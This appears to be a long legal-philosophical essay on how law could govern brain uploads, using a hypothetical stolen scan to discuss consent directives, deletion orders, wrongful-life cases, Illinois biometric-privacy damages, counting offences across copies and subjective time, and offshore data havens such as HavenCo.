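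The word "one" could be as hard to interpret as Mrs Cornel's "when I deem the time is right". Suppose the company starts an instance after Ana's death and the server fails a year later. If the company restarts the instance from its latest saved state, most people would say that Ana still has one instance. If it goes back to the original scan, it starts someone who has lived none of that year, and it could do this every week while claiming that it never ran more than one. The Supreme Court was willing to interpret an unclear directive by considering everything known about the patient. For a scan, the company should have to wait for a court to interpret the directive, since the delay does not harm a stored file.

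Without a term on speed, the company could run the instance at 100 times normal speed, and it would live through two years between weekly visits from Ana's widower. If there were no term on what the instance may be used for, the company could run it as a customer-service worker. The instance could object to either only if it could reach someone outside the company, so the trustee needs a right to speak to it in private.

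Revocation is difficult if Ana herself develops dementia and tells a nurse that she does not want to become a computer. Dworkin would disregard this if she had lost the capacity to decide, and she may have been counting on the upload as her only chance of surviving death. But starting an instance against her last expressed wish would be hard to undo, so the company should not run the scan until a judge has heard from people who knew her. If she asked for a hundred instances, the company should ignore the request, because only a competent person should be able to widen the permission.

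These terms would not have physically stopped the employee, but a trustee who checked the access logs might have discovered the theft, and the directive would prove that Ana had never consented to what the employee did. The directive would have more effect on the company, which will have the scan for decades and may be sold or go bankrupt. It should therefore end Ana's permission if the company changes hands, unless the trustee approves the new owner. If an instance is already running by then, the new owner should need the instance's agreement instead.

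## What a court can order for a copy that should not have been made

A court that finds an unlawful copy of a film or a customer database will usually order it destroyed. If the instance of Ana that the police found running is conscious, a court that ordered its destruction would be killing one of the victims.

### Deletion orders

American copyright law lets a judge impound suspect copies during a lawsuit. An earlier statute provided for destroying any that infringed. According to Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), Congress made this more flexible by allowing "destruction or other reasonable disposition", such as a sale. Ana's scan probably has no copyright, because it records a brain that nobody designed. But a law on uploads should allow the same flexibility, so that a judge can spare a copy instead of having to destroy it.

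The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also orders companies to delete what they have built from wrongly obtained data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it first did so in 2019, when it told Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived even partly from data it had harvested from Facebook users. In the best-known case, the FTC alleged that the photo storage app Everalbum had switched on face recognition for most users without asking, and had kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. The settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data. The FTC gave the settlement final approval on 6 May 2021, according to *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021).

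CyberScoop counted five such cases up to a pair of settlements with Amazon, one of them over its Ring cameras. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other regulators and private litigants have since taken up the remedy and widened its scope. The FTC now seems less keen on it. Its March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, did not require anyone to delete anything. On the same day, one of its commissioners said that people regard deletion as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). Clarifai deleted the 3 million photos anyway, along with the face-recognition models it had trained on them (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026), although nobody had accused it of wrongdoing (The Next Web,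 *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026).

Deleting a face-recognition model takes the benefit away from the company and hurts nobody else. But if the company holding Ana's scan had run it in breach of its promises, and the FTC had imposed the Everalbum terms, each instance would arguably be a model developed from her data, and the company would have 90 days to delete it. An instance running at 100 times normal speed would live through almost 25 years of its own time before the deadline, and then die because the company had deceived a customer. Deletion would still be the right order for recordings of the instance or a chatbot trained on its conversations.

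### Wrongful-life suits

Courts have already heard claims from people who would not exist but for someone's mistake. In a "wrongful life" suit, a disabled child seeks compensation from whoever gave the parents bad advice, arguing that with competent advice they would have avoided the birth.

The leading English case is *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), described in the High Court of Justice's *Toombes v Mitchell* (2020). Mrs McKay had rubella during pregnancy, and her daughter was born with severe disabilities. The daughter claimed that her mother would have had an abortion if the doctors had handled the pregnancy properly. The Court of Appeal threw out the claim before trial. It reasoned that the rubella had caused the disabilities, and that the only duty the doctors could have breached towards her was a duty to end her life, which would violate the sanctity of life. The judges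 also saw no way to calculate damages, because that would mean comparing her life with not existing. Parliament had by then ruled out such claims for later births.

The Supreme Court of California allowed part of a claim in the same year, in *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982). A hearing specialist had told the Turpins that their daughter Hope could hear normally, when she was deaf from a hereditary condition. They then had a second daughter, Joy, who was also deaf. The court refused Joy general damages, which compensate for pain and suffering, because no jury could rationally decide whether she was worse off than if she had never been born. But it let her claim the extra cost of teaching, training and hearing equipment throughout her life, because this cost was measurable and the court thought a child's care should not depend on whether her parents were available to sue. It sent the case back to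 the trial court without fixing a sum. Justice Mosk, dissenting, saw no principle that allowed one kind of damages and ruled out the other.

In *Harriton v Stephens* (2006), the High Court of Australia refused any damages to Alexia Harriton, who was born blind, deaf and intellectually disabled after a doctor wrongly assured her mother that she did not have rubella. Justice Crennan held that damages must put a plaintiff in the position she would have been in without the wrong, and that nobody can compare a life with non-existence. She concluded that "life with disabilities, like life, is not actionable." Justice Kirby replied in dissent that courts routinely award damages for pain, lost reputation and lost liberty, none of which has an exact value. Stretton's *Harriton v Stephens; Waller v James* (2006) also argues that the court's conclusions were unjustified. The result was harsh, because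 Harriton's parents had run out of time to bring their own claim.

France first allowed these claims and then abolished them. In the Perruche case, the Cour de cassation (2000) held that a child could claim for the loss resulting from his disability, because a doctor and a laboratory had prevented his mother from choosing an abortion. It left the amount to a lower court. Parliament reversed the rule on 4 March 2002 with a statute, quoted in Chossy's *Question écrite n° 44736*, under which nobody can claim to have been harmed by the mere fact of being born. Parents can still claim for their own loss, but not for the special costs of the child's disability (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *La loi anti-Perruche reste d'actualité*). The state is supposed to meet those costs. The European Court of Human Rights then ruled against France for applying the statute retroactively (Deprez, *Question écrite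 n° 77873*). In 2007 the Cour de cassation held that children harmed before the statute took effect must still receive compensation (AP-HP, *Cour de cassation, 1re chambre civile, 30 octobre 2007, n° 06-17325*).

The doctors in these cases failed to prevent a birth but did not cause the illness. The employee who stole Ana's scan deliberately started the instances and then caused their pain, so even the Australian reasoning would not excuse the torture. That reasoning might still defeat a claim by the surviving instance for having been started at all. The Californian compromise is the most useful for uploads, because an instance needs money for electricity and hardware more urgently than it needs a ruling on whether its life is worth living.

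### The non-identity problem

The judges faced the non-identity problem. An act normally harms people by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. An act that brings someone into existence cannot do this if their life is worth living, because without it they would not have existed. Parfit, who named the problem, described a 14-year-old girl who has a child at once and so gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. Her actual child is therefore no worse off for her choice, yet most people think she should have waited. The employee could similarly argue that the surviving instance would not exist without the theft.

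Parfit's answer was that we should sometimes compare outcomes rather than people. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than those who would have lived instead. This principle explains what is wrong with the girl's decision, but it doesn't help with Ana's instances, because without the theft there would have been no instances.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that an act can harm someone without leaving them worse off overall. In her example, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane over an island whose people he cannot contact, and one bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be glad of the gold, but the man still owes him something for the injury, because he imposed it without consent to give a benefit that nobody needed. Shiffrin's argument applies well to uploads, but it also implies that ordinary parents harm their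 children by having them, which many people find hard to accept.

The law could instead accept that starting an instance does not harm it, and treat the start as a wrong to the original. Ana, as the original, could then sue over the unauthorized running, and the instance could sue over anything that happened to it afterwards. This seems the safest basis for a statute, because a judge wouldn't have to decide whether starting an instance can harm it.

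English law already avoids the comparison with non-existence in some cases. Evie Toombes, who has a spinal defect, alleged that a doctor had failed to advise her mother to take folic acid before conceiving. With proper advice her mother would have waited a few weeks and had a different child, so the doctor argued that this was a claim for wrongful life. The High Court of Justice disagreed. The statute that bars claims like McKay's does not bar claims about events before conception, and its drafters wanted courts to compare such a child with the same child without the disability. But the judge added that a child who had inherited a genetic disease would have no claim, because the parents could not have had a healthy child whatever the circumstances of the conception.

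The problem does not arise for most of what happened to Ana's instances. Each instance existed, if only for a second, before the employee began to hurt it, so a court can compare the hour it went through with the same hour in comfortable surroundings. If the instance is the same person as Ana, the problem does not arise at all, because Ana existed before the theft.

The problem is more serious if the scan is damaged. Suppose the employee corrupted the file while copying it, and the resulting instance is in constant pain. Someone could have started a healthy instance from the intact scan, so the reasoning in *Toombes* would support a claim. If the scan had been faulty from the beginning, the instance would have no claim under the same reasoning. A law for uploads should drop that distinction and make whoever starts an instance without permission pay for its repair, whether the fault arose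 during copying or was already in the scan.

### Embryo mix-ups

When a clinic implants the wrong embryo, a court may have to decide who raises a child nobody meant to create that way. Tiffany Score and Steven Mills had a daughter, Shea, in December 2025 after treatment at a Florida clinic, and genetic tests showed she was related to neither of them. ABC News' *Couple reaches custody agreement with daughter's biological parents after alleged IVF mix-up* (2026) reports that the two couples settled custody themselves. Under an agreement filed in court on 12 June 2026, Score and Mills will raise Shea, and they intend to build a friendship with her genetic parents. Their lawsuit against the clinic continues.

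An Israeli case went all the way to the country's Supreme Court, which ruled in May 2025 that a girl should stay with the woman who had given birth to her. The Hastings Center's *Whose Child Is She?* explains that the majority relied on Israel's egg donation and surrogacy laws, and on the bond the child had formed in more than two years. Justice Daphne Barak-Erez dissented. The courts had kept the genetic parents away from the start, and she objected that the resulting bond then counted against them. According to Ynetnews' *Supreme Court rules baby in IVF mix-up to stay with parents*, the genetic parents may have contact with the girl. (Ynetnews also reports that all the justices agreed on where she should live, which is hard to square with the Hastings Center's account of the dissent.)

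In both cases the clinic's liability was a separate matter from the child's future, and nobody suggested that the mistake made the child less entitled to a home. A court should treat an unlawful instance the same way. Barak-Erez's objection is a good reason to act quickly, since an instance also forms attachments during litigation, and does so much faster if it is running at high speed. But unlike a baby, whose best interests a judge has to guess, an instance of Ana has an adult's mind and can say what it wants.

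### Orders for the surviving instance

The instance the police found has been reset, so it believes it is Ana and has just lain down in the scanner. The court's first order should take it out of the employee's control. Technicians would pause it, copy its current state to another machine, check the copy, resume it there and delete what remained on the old server. They must never run both copies, or the court would have created another unauthorized instance. If the instance doubted that it would survive being copied, it could ask the court to move the server instead.

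The instance would also need a guardian. Harriton sued through her father and Toombes through her mother, but Ana should not have this role, because her interests may conflict with the instance's. The company should not have it either, because the instance may want to sue it for failing to keep the scan safe. An independent lawyer or a public official would be better. Unlike a child's guardian, this person would make decisions for the instance only if it was too damaged to make its own. The guardian would mainly sign contracts and bring lawsuits on its behalf while the law did not let it do so itself.

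The new host could be a university, a public data centre or a company that the guardian chose. The court should require the host to run the instance at normal speed unless the instance asks otherwise, give it a private line to its guardian, and let it move elsewhere. The court should also bar everyone involved from making further copies, apart from the instance's own backups.

The employee should pay the running costs. *Turpin* supports this, even if the employee argues that the instance gained a life from the crime. American courts reduce damages when a wrongful act also benefited the victim, but only if the benefit is to the same interest that the act harmed. Being alive does not lower the instance's running costs, so it should not reduce the damages for them.

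The bill could be very large, because an upload need never die of old age. If hosting one instance cost $20,000 a year, a fund earning 2% above inflation would need $1 million to pay for it indefinitely. If all thousand instances had survived, the total would be $1 billion, which few employees could pay. Compulsory insurance for companies that store scans would cover most thefts, and a public fund would cover the rest, much as France moved the cost of disability from doctors to the state. An instance that can work should eventually support itself, as other adults do, but it is unfair to expect this while the law prevents it from making a contract or owning its wages.

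The copy needs a legal identity. The simplest arrangement would be a new entry in a civil register, with a new name and the date the copy was first run. Its link to Ana, the person scanned, should be confidential, partly to spare it the kind of stigma Macintosh feared for clones. It would start without Ana's debts, criminal record or professional licences. If Ana is a nurse, the copy knows as much about nursing as she did on the day of the scan, so the licensing board could let it sit the examination without repeating the training.

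Damages should compensate the instance for what happened after it started, including the pain and the loss of its memories. A statute should also state that an instance can be a victim of the crime that created it. In 2017 the English Court of Appeal heard the case of a boy who had disabilities because his mother's father had raped her. It held that he could not claim from the criminal injuries compensation scheme because he had not yet been conceived at the time of the crime. A scheme with similar wording might exclude every instance whose complaint was that someone had started it.

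### Ana's claims and the instance's

Neither Ana nor the instance has done anything wrong. Ana is still alive, and the instance remembers owning her home, marrying her husband and choosing her passwords.

Ana should keep all her property. If she and a thousand instances had to share a $500,000 house equally, each would get about $500, and anyone could ruin her by starting more instances. The instance's claim is against the employee who put it in this position. If Ana dies, her will should decide what the instance inherits, and without a will the instance should not automatically displace her husband or children.

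Ana should also keep her name for official purposes, since a bank has to know which of them is its customer. The instance could still use her first name with friends. It should not use her passwords or impersonate her, and a court could forbid both before any harm occurs.

Memories are harder to divide, because Ana and the instance both remember her whole past up to the scan. Nobody should be able to make the instance forget, even if Ana dislikes someone else knowing her secrets, but she can fairly ask it to keep them confidential. Similarly, sisters who grew up together may each write about their own childhood but may not publish each other's medical records. The instance should owe Ana the same duty of confidentiality, and Ana should owe it one for anything it tells her about its life after the scan.

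The instance would probably miss Ana's family most. A court cannot make her husband treat it as his wife, and he would still be married to Ana alone. Adult relatives can decide whether to see it. For young children, the Israeli arrangement of contact without parental rights is a reasonable model, if contact is good for the child. A private agreement like the one in Florida would be better than a judgment, and Ana and the instance might reach one more easily than strangers would, because each knows what the other cared about on the day of the scan.

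Ana might not want an agreement. Her directive allowed one instance after her death, and she could argue that a court would finish what the thief began if it let this one continue. This is her best argument, and it resembles Barak-Erez's. The thief took her control over whether anyone else would have her mind, and an injunction could normally restore that control. But restoring it now would require killing someone who had no part in the theft. Crennan observed in *Harriton* that a murderer cannot plead that the victim would have been better off never having been born, and the plea that the victim should never have existed should fail too.

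Suppose Ana had foreseen the theft and written, "If anyone starts me unlawfully, stop me at once." The instance remembers writing this and may still agree. If it does, the court should check that nobody has tampered with its mind, give it time to reconsider, and then respect its decision as it would a competent patient's refusal of life support. If it disagrees, its present wish should prevail. The court should not treat a claim for damages as agreement to be stopped because, as Kirby pointed out, plaintiffs in wrongful-life suits do not ask for their lives to end.

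### Scans, paused instances and running instances

A court has to know which kind of file it is dealing with before it orders anyone to delete it.

| What the police find | What deletion would destroy | What the court should order |
|---|---|---|
| A scan that nobody has run | A record of the original at the moment of the scan | Deletion if the original wants it, or return to her |
| A paused instance | Everything the instance has experienced since it started | Safe storage, then resumption on a safe host |
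| A running instance | The same, and a life in progress | Transfer to a safe host without deletion |

The FTC's remedy works well for an unused stolen scan. If the company still has its own copy, Ana loses nothing when the stolen one is destroyed, and no one else is harmed because the scan has never been run. The main exception is when Ana has died and the stolen copy is the only one left. If her directive asked for an upload after her death, the court should give the file to her trustee, because destroying it would end her last chance of being uploaded.

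A paused instance looks much the same on a disk as a copy that has never run, but it may contain years of someone's life. Investigators could tell the difference without running either file, by comparing it with the original scan and reading the server's logs. The pause gives the court time to find a host and funding, but it should have a deadline, because an endless pause amounts to deletion. Ana's objection should not prevent resumption, since otherwise the employee could have settled the dispute in her favour by pausing the instance before the police arrived.

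The most difficult case is an instance that someone has reset and then paused without running it again. Its file may be identical to the unused scan. If it is, and no snapshot of the instance's erased experiences survives, the court could treat the instance as a scan for the purpose of this order, because deleting it would destroy nothing that the scan lacks. Treating it as a scan would not reduce the sentence for the reset.

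## An Illinois privacy law and the counting of harms across copies, speeds and erased memories

The employee took one scan of one woman and used it to torment a thousand instances for 100 subjective hours each. A prosecutor could count this as one crime, a thousand or a hundred thousand. Illinois faced a similar question about how to count violations involving fingerprints, and its highest court and its legislature gave different answers.

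### Fingerprints at White Castle

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 forbids a company to collect someone's fingerprint without first explaining why and getting written consent. It also forbids passing the data to anyone else without consent. Victims can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and Locke Lord's *BIPA Claims Accrue With Each Scan* (2023) notes that they need not prove any actual injury. (The Act would not cover Ana's scan, because its list of identifiers includes eyes, hands, faces and voices but not brains.)

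Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle. Employees had to scan a finger to see a pay stub or use a company computer, and an outside firm checked each scan. White Castle did not ask Cothron for consent until 2018. When she sued, the company argued that she was too late, because any violation had happened in 2008, when she first used the system after the Act took effect. She replied that every scan was a new violation, so her claims over the recent scans were still in time.

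In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court agreed with her by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the system had to capture a fingerprint each time to compare it with the stored one, and that each capture without consent broke the law. White Castle estimated that this reading could cost it more than $17 billion for up to 9,500 workers, or about $1.8 million per worker. The majority thought the statute was clear and had to be applied even if the result was harsh. But it added that trial judges could award less, saw no sign that legislators had wanted to bankrupt businesses, and invited the legislature to reconsider the damages.

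Justice Overstreet argued in dissent that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once. He wrote that you can tell someone your middle name any number of times but disclose it only the first time. This reasoning holds for secrets, because once a thief has Ana's scan, a second file on the same disk takes little more from her. But someone who was hurt yesterday can be hurt again today, so the reasoning fails for pain. The right way to count offences therefore depends on what each offence is meant to protect, and a law on uploads may need more than one way of counting.

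### One recovery per person

Under an amendment signed in August 2024, a person is now entitled to "at most, one recovery" if a company repeatedly collects the same fingerprint from them by the same method. The same limit applies if the company repeatedly sends the fingerprint to the same recipient.

Judges in three federal cases then held that the limit did not apply to lawsuits filed before the amendment. One of them had first ruled that it did apply, which brought the plaintiff's claim below the $75,000 he needed to stay in federal court, but later changed course. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed all three decisions in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. The court reasoned that the amendment changed what a plaintiff can recover but not what a company must do, and that Illinois courts apply such changes to pending cases (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues,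 2026, *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*).

Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* reports that the ruling reduced truck driver Reginald Clay's claim from 1,500 violations, which could have been worth $7.5 million, to one. During the argument, one judge had remarked that billions of dollars seemed to "turn on how we label the change" (Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*). The decision does not bind Illinois courts, several of which had already refused to apply the amendment to older cases. The state's appellate courts had not yet ruled when the law firm Thompson Coburn wrote *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

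Total damages can be large even when they are counted per person. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports that a class action against Apple can proceed. The $32.5bn would pay $5,000 to each of 6.5 million people.

For uploads, the amendment's rule would be far too lenient. All thousand instances came from one scan of one person, so Ana could recover damages only once, and the employee would owe nothing more for the last 999. The majority in *Cothron* had the same worry, quoting an earlier opinion that companies would have "little incentive to course correct" if later violations had no consequences.

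But the Seventh Circuit reconciled its decision with *Cothron* in a way worth copying. It held that *Cothron* had decided when a claim arises and had not interpreted the section on damages. On that reading, a court can count every scan when deciding whether a lawsuit is in time, but count people rather than scans when setting damages. A law on uploads could likewise use one count to decide what someone is guilty of and another to set the punishment.

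### The unit of prosecution

Criminal lawyers call what counts as one offence the "unit of prosecution". The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. United States* (1955). The defendant had taken two women across a state line for prostitution, on the same trip in the same vehicle. He pleaded guilty to two counts, one for each woman, and received two consecutive terms of two and a half years. The Court held that he had committed only one offence. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Congress could have made each woman a separate offence but had not clearly done so, and that courts should resolve such doubts in favour of the lighter punishment. Three dissenters replied that Congress wanted to protect individual women, and surely did not mean to make things easier for a man who transported them "by the bus load".

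The dissenters explained the law's purpose better, but drafters have to work with Frankfurter's rule. If a statute merely prohibited "running a scan", the employee's lawyer would cite *Bell* and argue that starting a thousand instances with one command was a single offence.

*Bell* concerned several victims of one act. In *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court had dealt with repeated acts, and held that a man who sold morphine to the same buyer twice had committed two offences, however closely one sale followed the other. It quoted a treatise under which a single impulse supports one charge, no matter how long the action lasts, while successive impulses support separate charges. (*Blockburger* is better known for its test of when one act breaks two laws. They are separate offences if each requires proof of something the other does not. Running Ana's scan requires proof that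 consent was missing and torture requires proof of suffering, so a prosecutor could charge both.)

The impulse test works badly for software. It finds a thousand impulses when an employee resets an instance by hand a thousand times but only one when a short script does the same thing, although the instance suffers just as much. Existing cases on repeated offences against one person do not settle how to count them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCray v. U.S.* (1972), a justice asked whether a man can "induce" the same woman into prostitution several times or only once, but the Court did not decide. A statute on uploads should count what happens to the instances, regardless of how many separate actions the operator took.

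### When a scan spreads

Ana herself could be hurt repeatedly if her scan circulated. The nearest precedent is *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Doyle Paroline had two images of a woman whose uncle had sexually abused her as a child. Thousands of other people also had images of her, and she put her losses, mostly future earnings and the cost of therapy, at about $3.4 million. The Supreme Court accepted that in a sense every viewing repeats the abuse, but it refused to make Paroline pay for everything. It told trial courts to order an amount that reflected each offender's part in causing the losses.

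Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, would have made every offender liable for the whole sum. Chief Justice Roberts, also dissenting, would have awarded nothing because he thought the statute gave judges no way to calculate each offender's share. Congress later set a minimum of $3,000 per offender.

Suppose the employee had published Ana's scan and 10,000 strangers had each run it for an hour. Ana's fear and humiliation would have 10,000 causes, and nobody could say how much any one stranger had added. It seems fair for each stranger to pay a modest share of the damages for that loss, with a fixed minimum. But only the stranger who ran an instance would have caused that instance's pain, so that stranger should pay for all of it.

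### Does an exact copy add suffering?

If we count instances, we assume that each one adds suffering. But if the employee sent the same signals to all thousand instances on reliable machines, they would have passed through identical states at the same time. It is unclear whether that would be a thousand experiences or one experience running in a thousand places.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls these views Duplication and Unification, and defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and torturing somebody would do no harm as long as the victim's exact brain state already existed elsewhere. Bostrom thinks this is very hard to believe. He adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, and Unification would imply that nobody could cause any pain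 at all. Unification also implies that a brain might start producing experience at 10:32 one night, because it had reached a state never found anywhere else, and stop two minutes later.

Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals. Surgeons swap one small part at a time until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains at the start, you end up at the other end of the table, though you never moved at any particular moment. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along, and eventually that there is only one person in all conscious life. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there are still two brains on the table at every moment, with an experience in each.

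That reply seems right, and the argument from torture is strong. The argument from cosmology is weaker than it looks, because an infinite universe also poses a problem for Duplication. If infinitely many people are already in pain, one more victim does not increase the number.

A legislature can adopt Duplication without being certain of it. Under Unification, the employee could escape 999 charges by hurting every instance in exactly the same way. If Duplication is wrong, a person guilty of at least one count receives some extra punishment. The choice would also rarely matter, because once the instances saw or felt anything different from one another, the count would be a thousand under either view.

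The choice matters more for backup hardware. A careful host might run each upload on two processors that check each other's work, which would be two instances on a crude count. Bostrom imagines an engineer splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise with insulation. Once no current can cross, there are two computers, because each could respond differently to a different input. If the engineer only doubles each component and rejoins the outputs after every step, the halves cannot respond differently and there is still one mind. Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences may be a fraction when the parts are unreliable. A court could adopt the simple part of his argument and count machines separately only if they could respond independently.

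### Fast time and forgotten time

Bostrom and Shulman list several ways the amount of experience can grow. There can be more copies, one subject can repeat an experience, or an experience can last longer subjectively. They also hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. Speed alone therefore adds no suffering, but it lets an operator inflict far more suffering in an hour.

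Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time", which holds that when the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. They state the principle without arguing for it, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* still lists the issue as unresolved.

For pain, the principle seems clearly right. If courts counted clock time, the employee could have made 100 hours of torture count as one by buying a faster computer. Subjective time in this sense depends on how fast the mind runs, not on how long the ordeal seemed to last. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that a stimulant can make a person's thoughts race without much changing the speed at which the brain works. To measure subjective time, a court would need only the server's record of how fast the instance ran.

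Resetting an instance should not reduce the count because, as Melzer argued, forgetting suffering does not cancel it. Forgetting spares an instance the nightmares that a human survivor might have for years, but it also makes every repetition a complete shock to someone who cannot know that the last one ended. A court should count the pain of each run in full and treat any lasting trauma as a further harm.

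### Four ways to count

In a variation of Ana's case, the employee starts only one instance, puts it through the same 100 subjective hours 1,000 times, and resets it after each run. At 100 times normal speed, this would take almost six weeks. The last column applies the Illinois Act's higher figure to the original case.

| Rule | 1,000 instances, once each | One instance, 1,000 times | Damages at $5,000 a count |
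|---|---|---|---|
| Per act | 1, if one command started them all | 1 if a script did the resets, 1,000 if the employee did | $5,000 |
| Per original | 1 | 1 | $5,000 |
| Per instance | 1,000 | 1 | $5 million |
| Per subjective hour | 100,000 | 100,000 | $500 million |

Counting acts deters people from starting but not from continuing. It also makes the result depend on how someone wrote a script. None of the offences against uploads seems to need this rule.

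**Counting originals** suits the offences of taking, possessing and copying a scan, which mainly wrong the person scanned. An employee who copied 500 customers' scans with one command would have 500 victims. For torture, the rule gives absurd results. Tormenting one instance each of a thousand people would lead to a thousand counts, but tormenting a thousand instances of Ana would lead to only one.

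**Counting instances** gives an operator a reason not to start another one. But it ignores duration, so an instance that suffered continuously for 11.4 years would count the same as one that suffered for a second. It also rewards resets, because the employee could have reduced a thousand counts to one by resetting and reusing the same instance. The law can prevent this by counting an instance again each time someone resets and reruns it.

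The rule can also produce enormous damages from very little harm. Suppose a company's faulty backup system started a million instances and stopped them a second later. Nobody would have committed a crime, because nobody intended it, but damages of $1,000 per instance would come to $1 billion.

**Counting subjective hours** comes closest to measuring suffering, and gives the same total in both versions of the case. But it should count only the hours in which an instance is suffering. If it also counted unauthorized running, a thief who had started a contented instance would face a longer sentence for every hour it lived, and so would have an incentive to pause or delete it.

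Even for pain, the total number of hours does not fully measure the harm. One person who suffers for eleven years goes through about as many hours of pain as a thousand people who suffer for four days each, but the one person's suffering is arguably worse because exhaustion and despair build up. A judge should be able to take this into account.

### Charging and sentencing

Prosecutors should charge one count per instance, and judges should base the sentence partly on subjective time. A conviction on a thousand counts shows that there were a thousand victims, which a single count would not. But multiplying the sentence in the same way would be absurd, because at 14 years for each unauthorized run, the employee would get 14,000 years before any penalty for torture.

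Spain has dealt with a similar problem. In 2007 a court there sentenced two of the men behind the Madrid train bombings to nearly 43,000 years each, counting every person killed or injured, but Spanish law limited the time they could serve to 40 years.

Once an offender has reached a limit of that kind, further victims add nothing to the sentence. A sliding scale would postpone that point. Suppose torture lasting up to 10 subjective hours carried a sentence of 10 years, and every tenfold increase in hours added four years. The employee's 100,000 hours would then bring 26 years, and doubling the total would always add about 14 months. Critics could fairly object that the thousandth instance's 100 hours of agony would lengthen the sentence by only about 15 hours. No scale can avoid this problem, because the offender has one lifetime and the victims may number in the thousands. The law could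 also offer a substantial reduction to anyone who stops and hands over the instances unharmed, which would give even an offender facing the maximum a reason to stop.

Compensation need not taper in the same way. Each surviving instance should receive its own award, and the awards for deleted ones could go to a fund that pays for hosting other victims. *Bell* shows why the statute should say all this expressly:

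> (1) Each instance is a separate victim, and an instance that a person resets and runs again counts as a further instance. (2) Machines that cannot respond independently of each other count as one instance. (3) When sentencing for torture, a court must consider the total subjective time the victims suffered, whether or not they remember it. (4) The total sentence may not exceed 40 years.

### Limitation periods and prison terms

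White Castle's argument about timing would be dangerous for uploads. If only the first run counted as a violation, a thief could run Ana's scan once in secret, wait for the limitation period to end, and then run it freely. *Cothron* avoids this by giving every violation its own limitation period. But in Illinois each claim still expires after five years, so an instance that someone had tormented every week for twenty years would lose its claims for the first fifteen.

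The same court's decision in *Feltmeier v. Feltmeier* (2003) offers a better model. It treated a husband's years of abuse as one continuing wrong, so the limitation period began only when the abuse stopped. This rule suits repeated torture of one instance because the whole series would remain open to claims, though each run would still count separately for damages.

Once a limitation period has begun, the court has to decide whether to measure it in calendar time or in the time the instance experiences. Five calendar years could be centuries to a fast instance, and less than two days to one running at a thousandth of normal speed. Calendar time is the fairer measure, because defendants age and witnesses die in calendar time. But the period should not run while an instance is paused, and a guardian should be able to sue on behalf of an instance that runs too slowly to act in time.

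Prison terms raise the reverse problem if the offender is an upload. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a four-year sentence should last four years by the clock or four subjective years. For an upload running at 100 times normal speed, four clock years would be 400 subjective years, while four subjective years would pass in about two weeks of clock time.

Courts should measure punishment in subjective time, since that is what the prisoner lives through. However, prison also keeps dangerous people away from the public, and two weeks of clock time does little to protect the public. Running the prisoner at normal speed would make subjective and clock time match. The law should forbid anyone to speed up a prisoner to make a sentence harsher, or to scan a human offender so that a copy can serve thousands of years. It should also prohibit resetting prisoners. If someone reset a prisoner who had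 served three years, the prisoner would not remember those years, but the court should still count them as served.

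## Enforcement across borders, from data havens to private servers

A court can sentence the employee only if police find the server and have the power to search it. The employee made both harder by taking Ana's scan abroad. Others have tried to put computers beyond the reach of the law by setting up "data havens", which promise to host what other countries forbid. Two of these havens failed for different reasons.

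### HavenCo

In 2000, American entrepreneurs opened a hosting company called HavenCo on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) recounts that HavenCo would host almost anything except spam, child pornography and the laundering of drug money. The company expected businesses to pay for storage that no court could subpoena, and forecast revenue of up to $65 million by the end of its third year.

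HavenCo got about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The firm that provided its cable connection went bankrupt, and the replacement satellite link carried only 128 kilobits a second. At that speed, a 2.6-petabyte model of a human brain would take more than 5,000 years to transfer, although a boat could deliver it on disks in an afternoon. HavenCo also owed money to Bates's family, who cared about Sealand's reputation and in 2002 turned away a customer that planned to stream films. That November the family agreed to take over the company. According to Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, they broke the agreement within days and locked him out, though Bates's son disputes his account. HavenCo had chosen Sealand because it claimed to be a sovereign state and offered permissive laws. But Sealand had no institutions that could hold the family to an agreement, and the company had rejected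 any other country's authority over what happened there, so Lackey had nowhere to appeal. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law.

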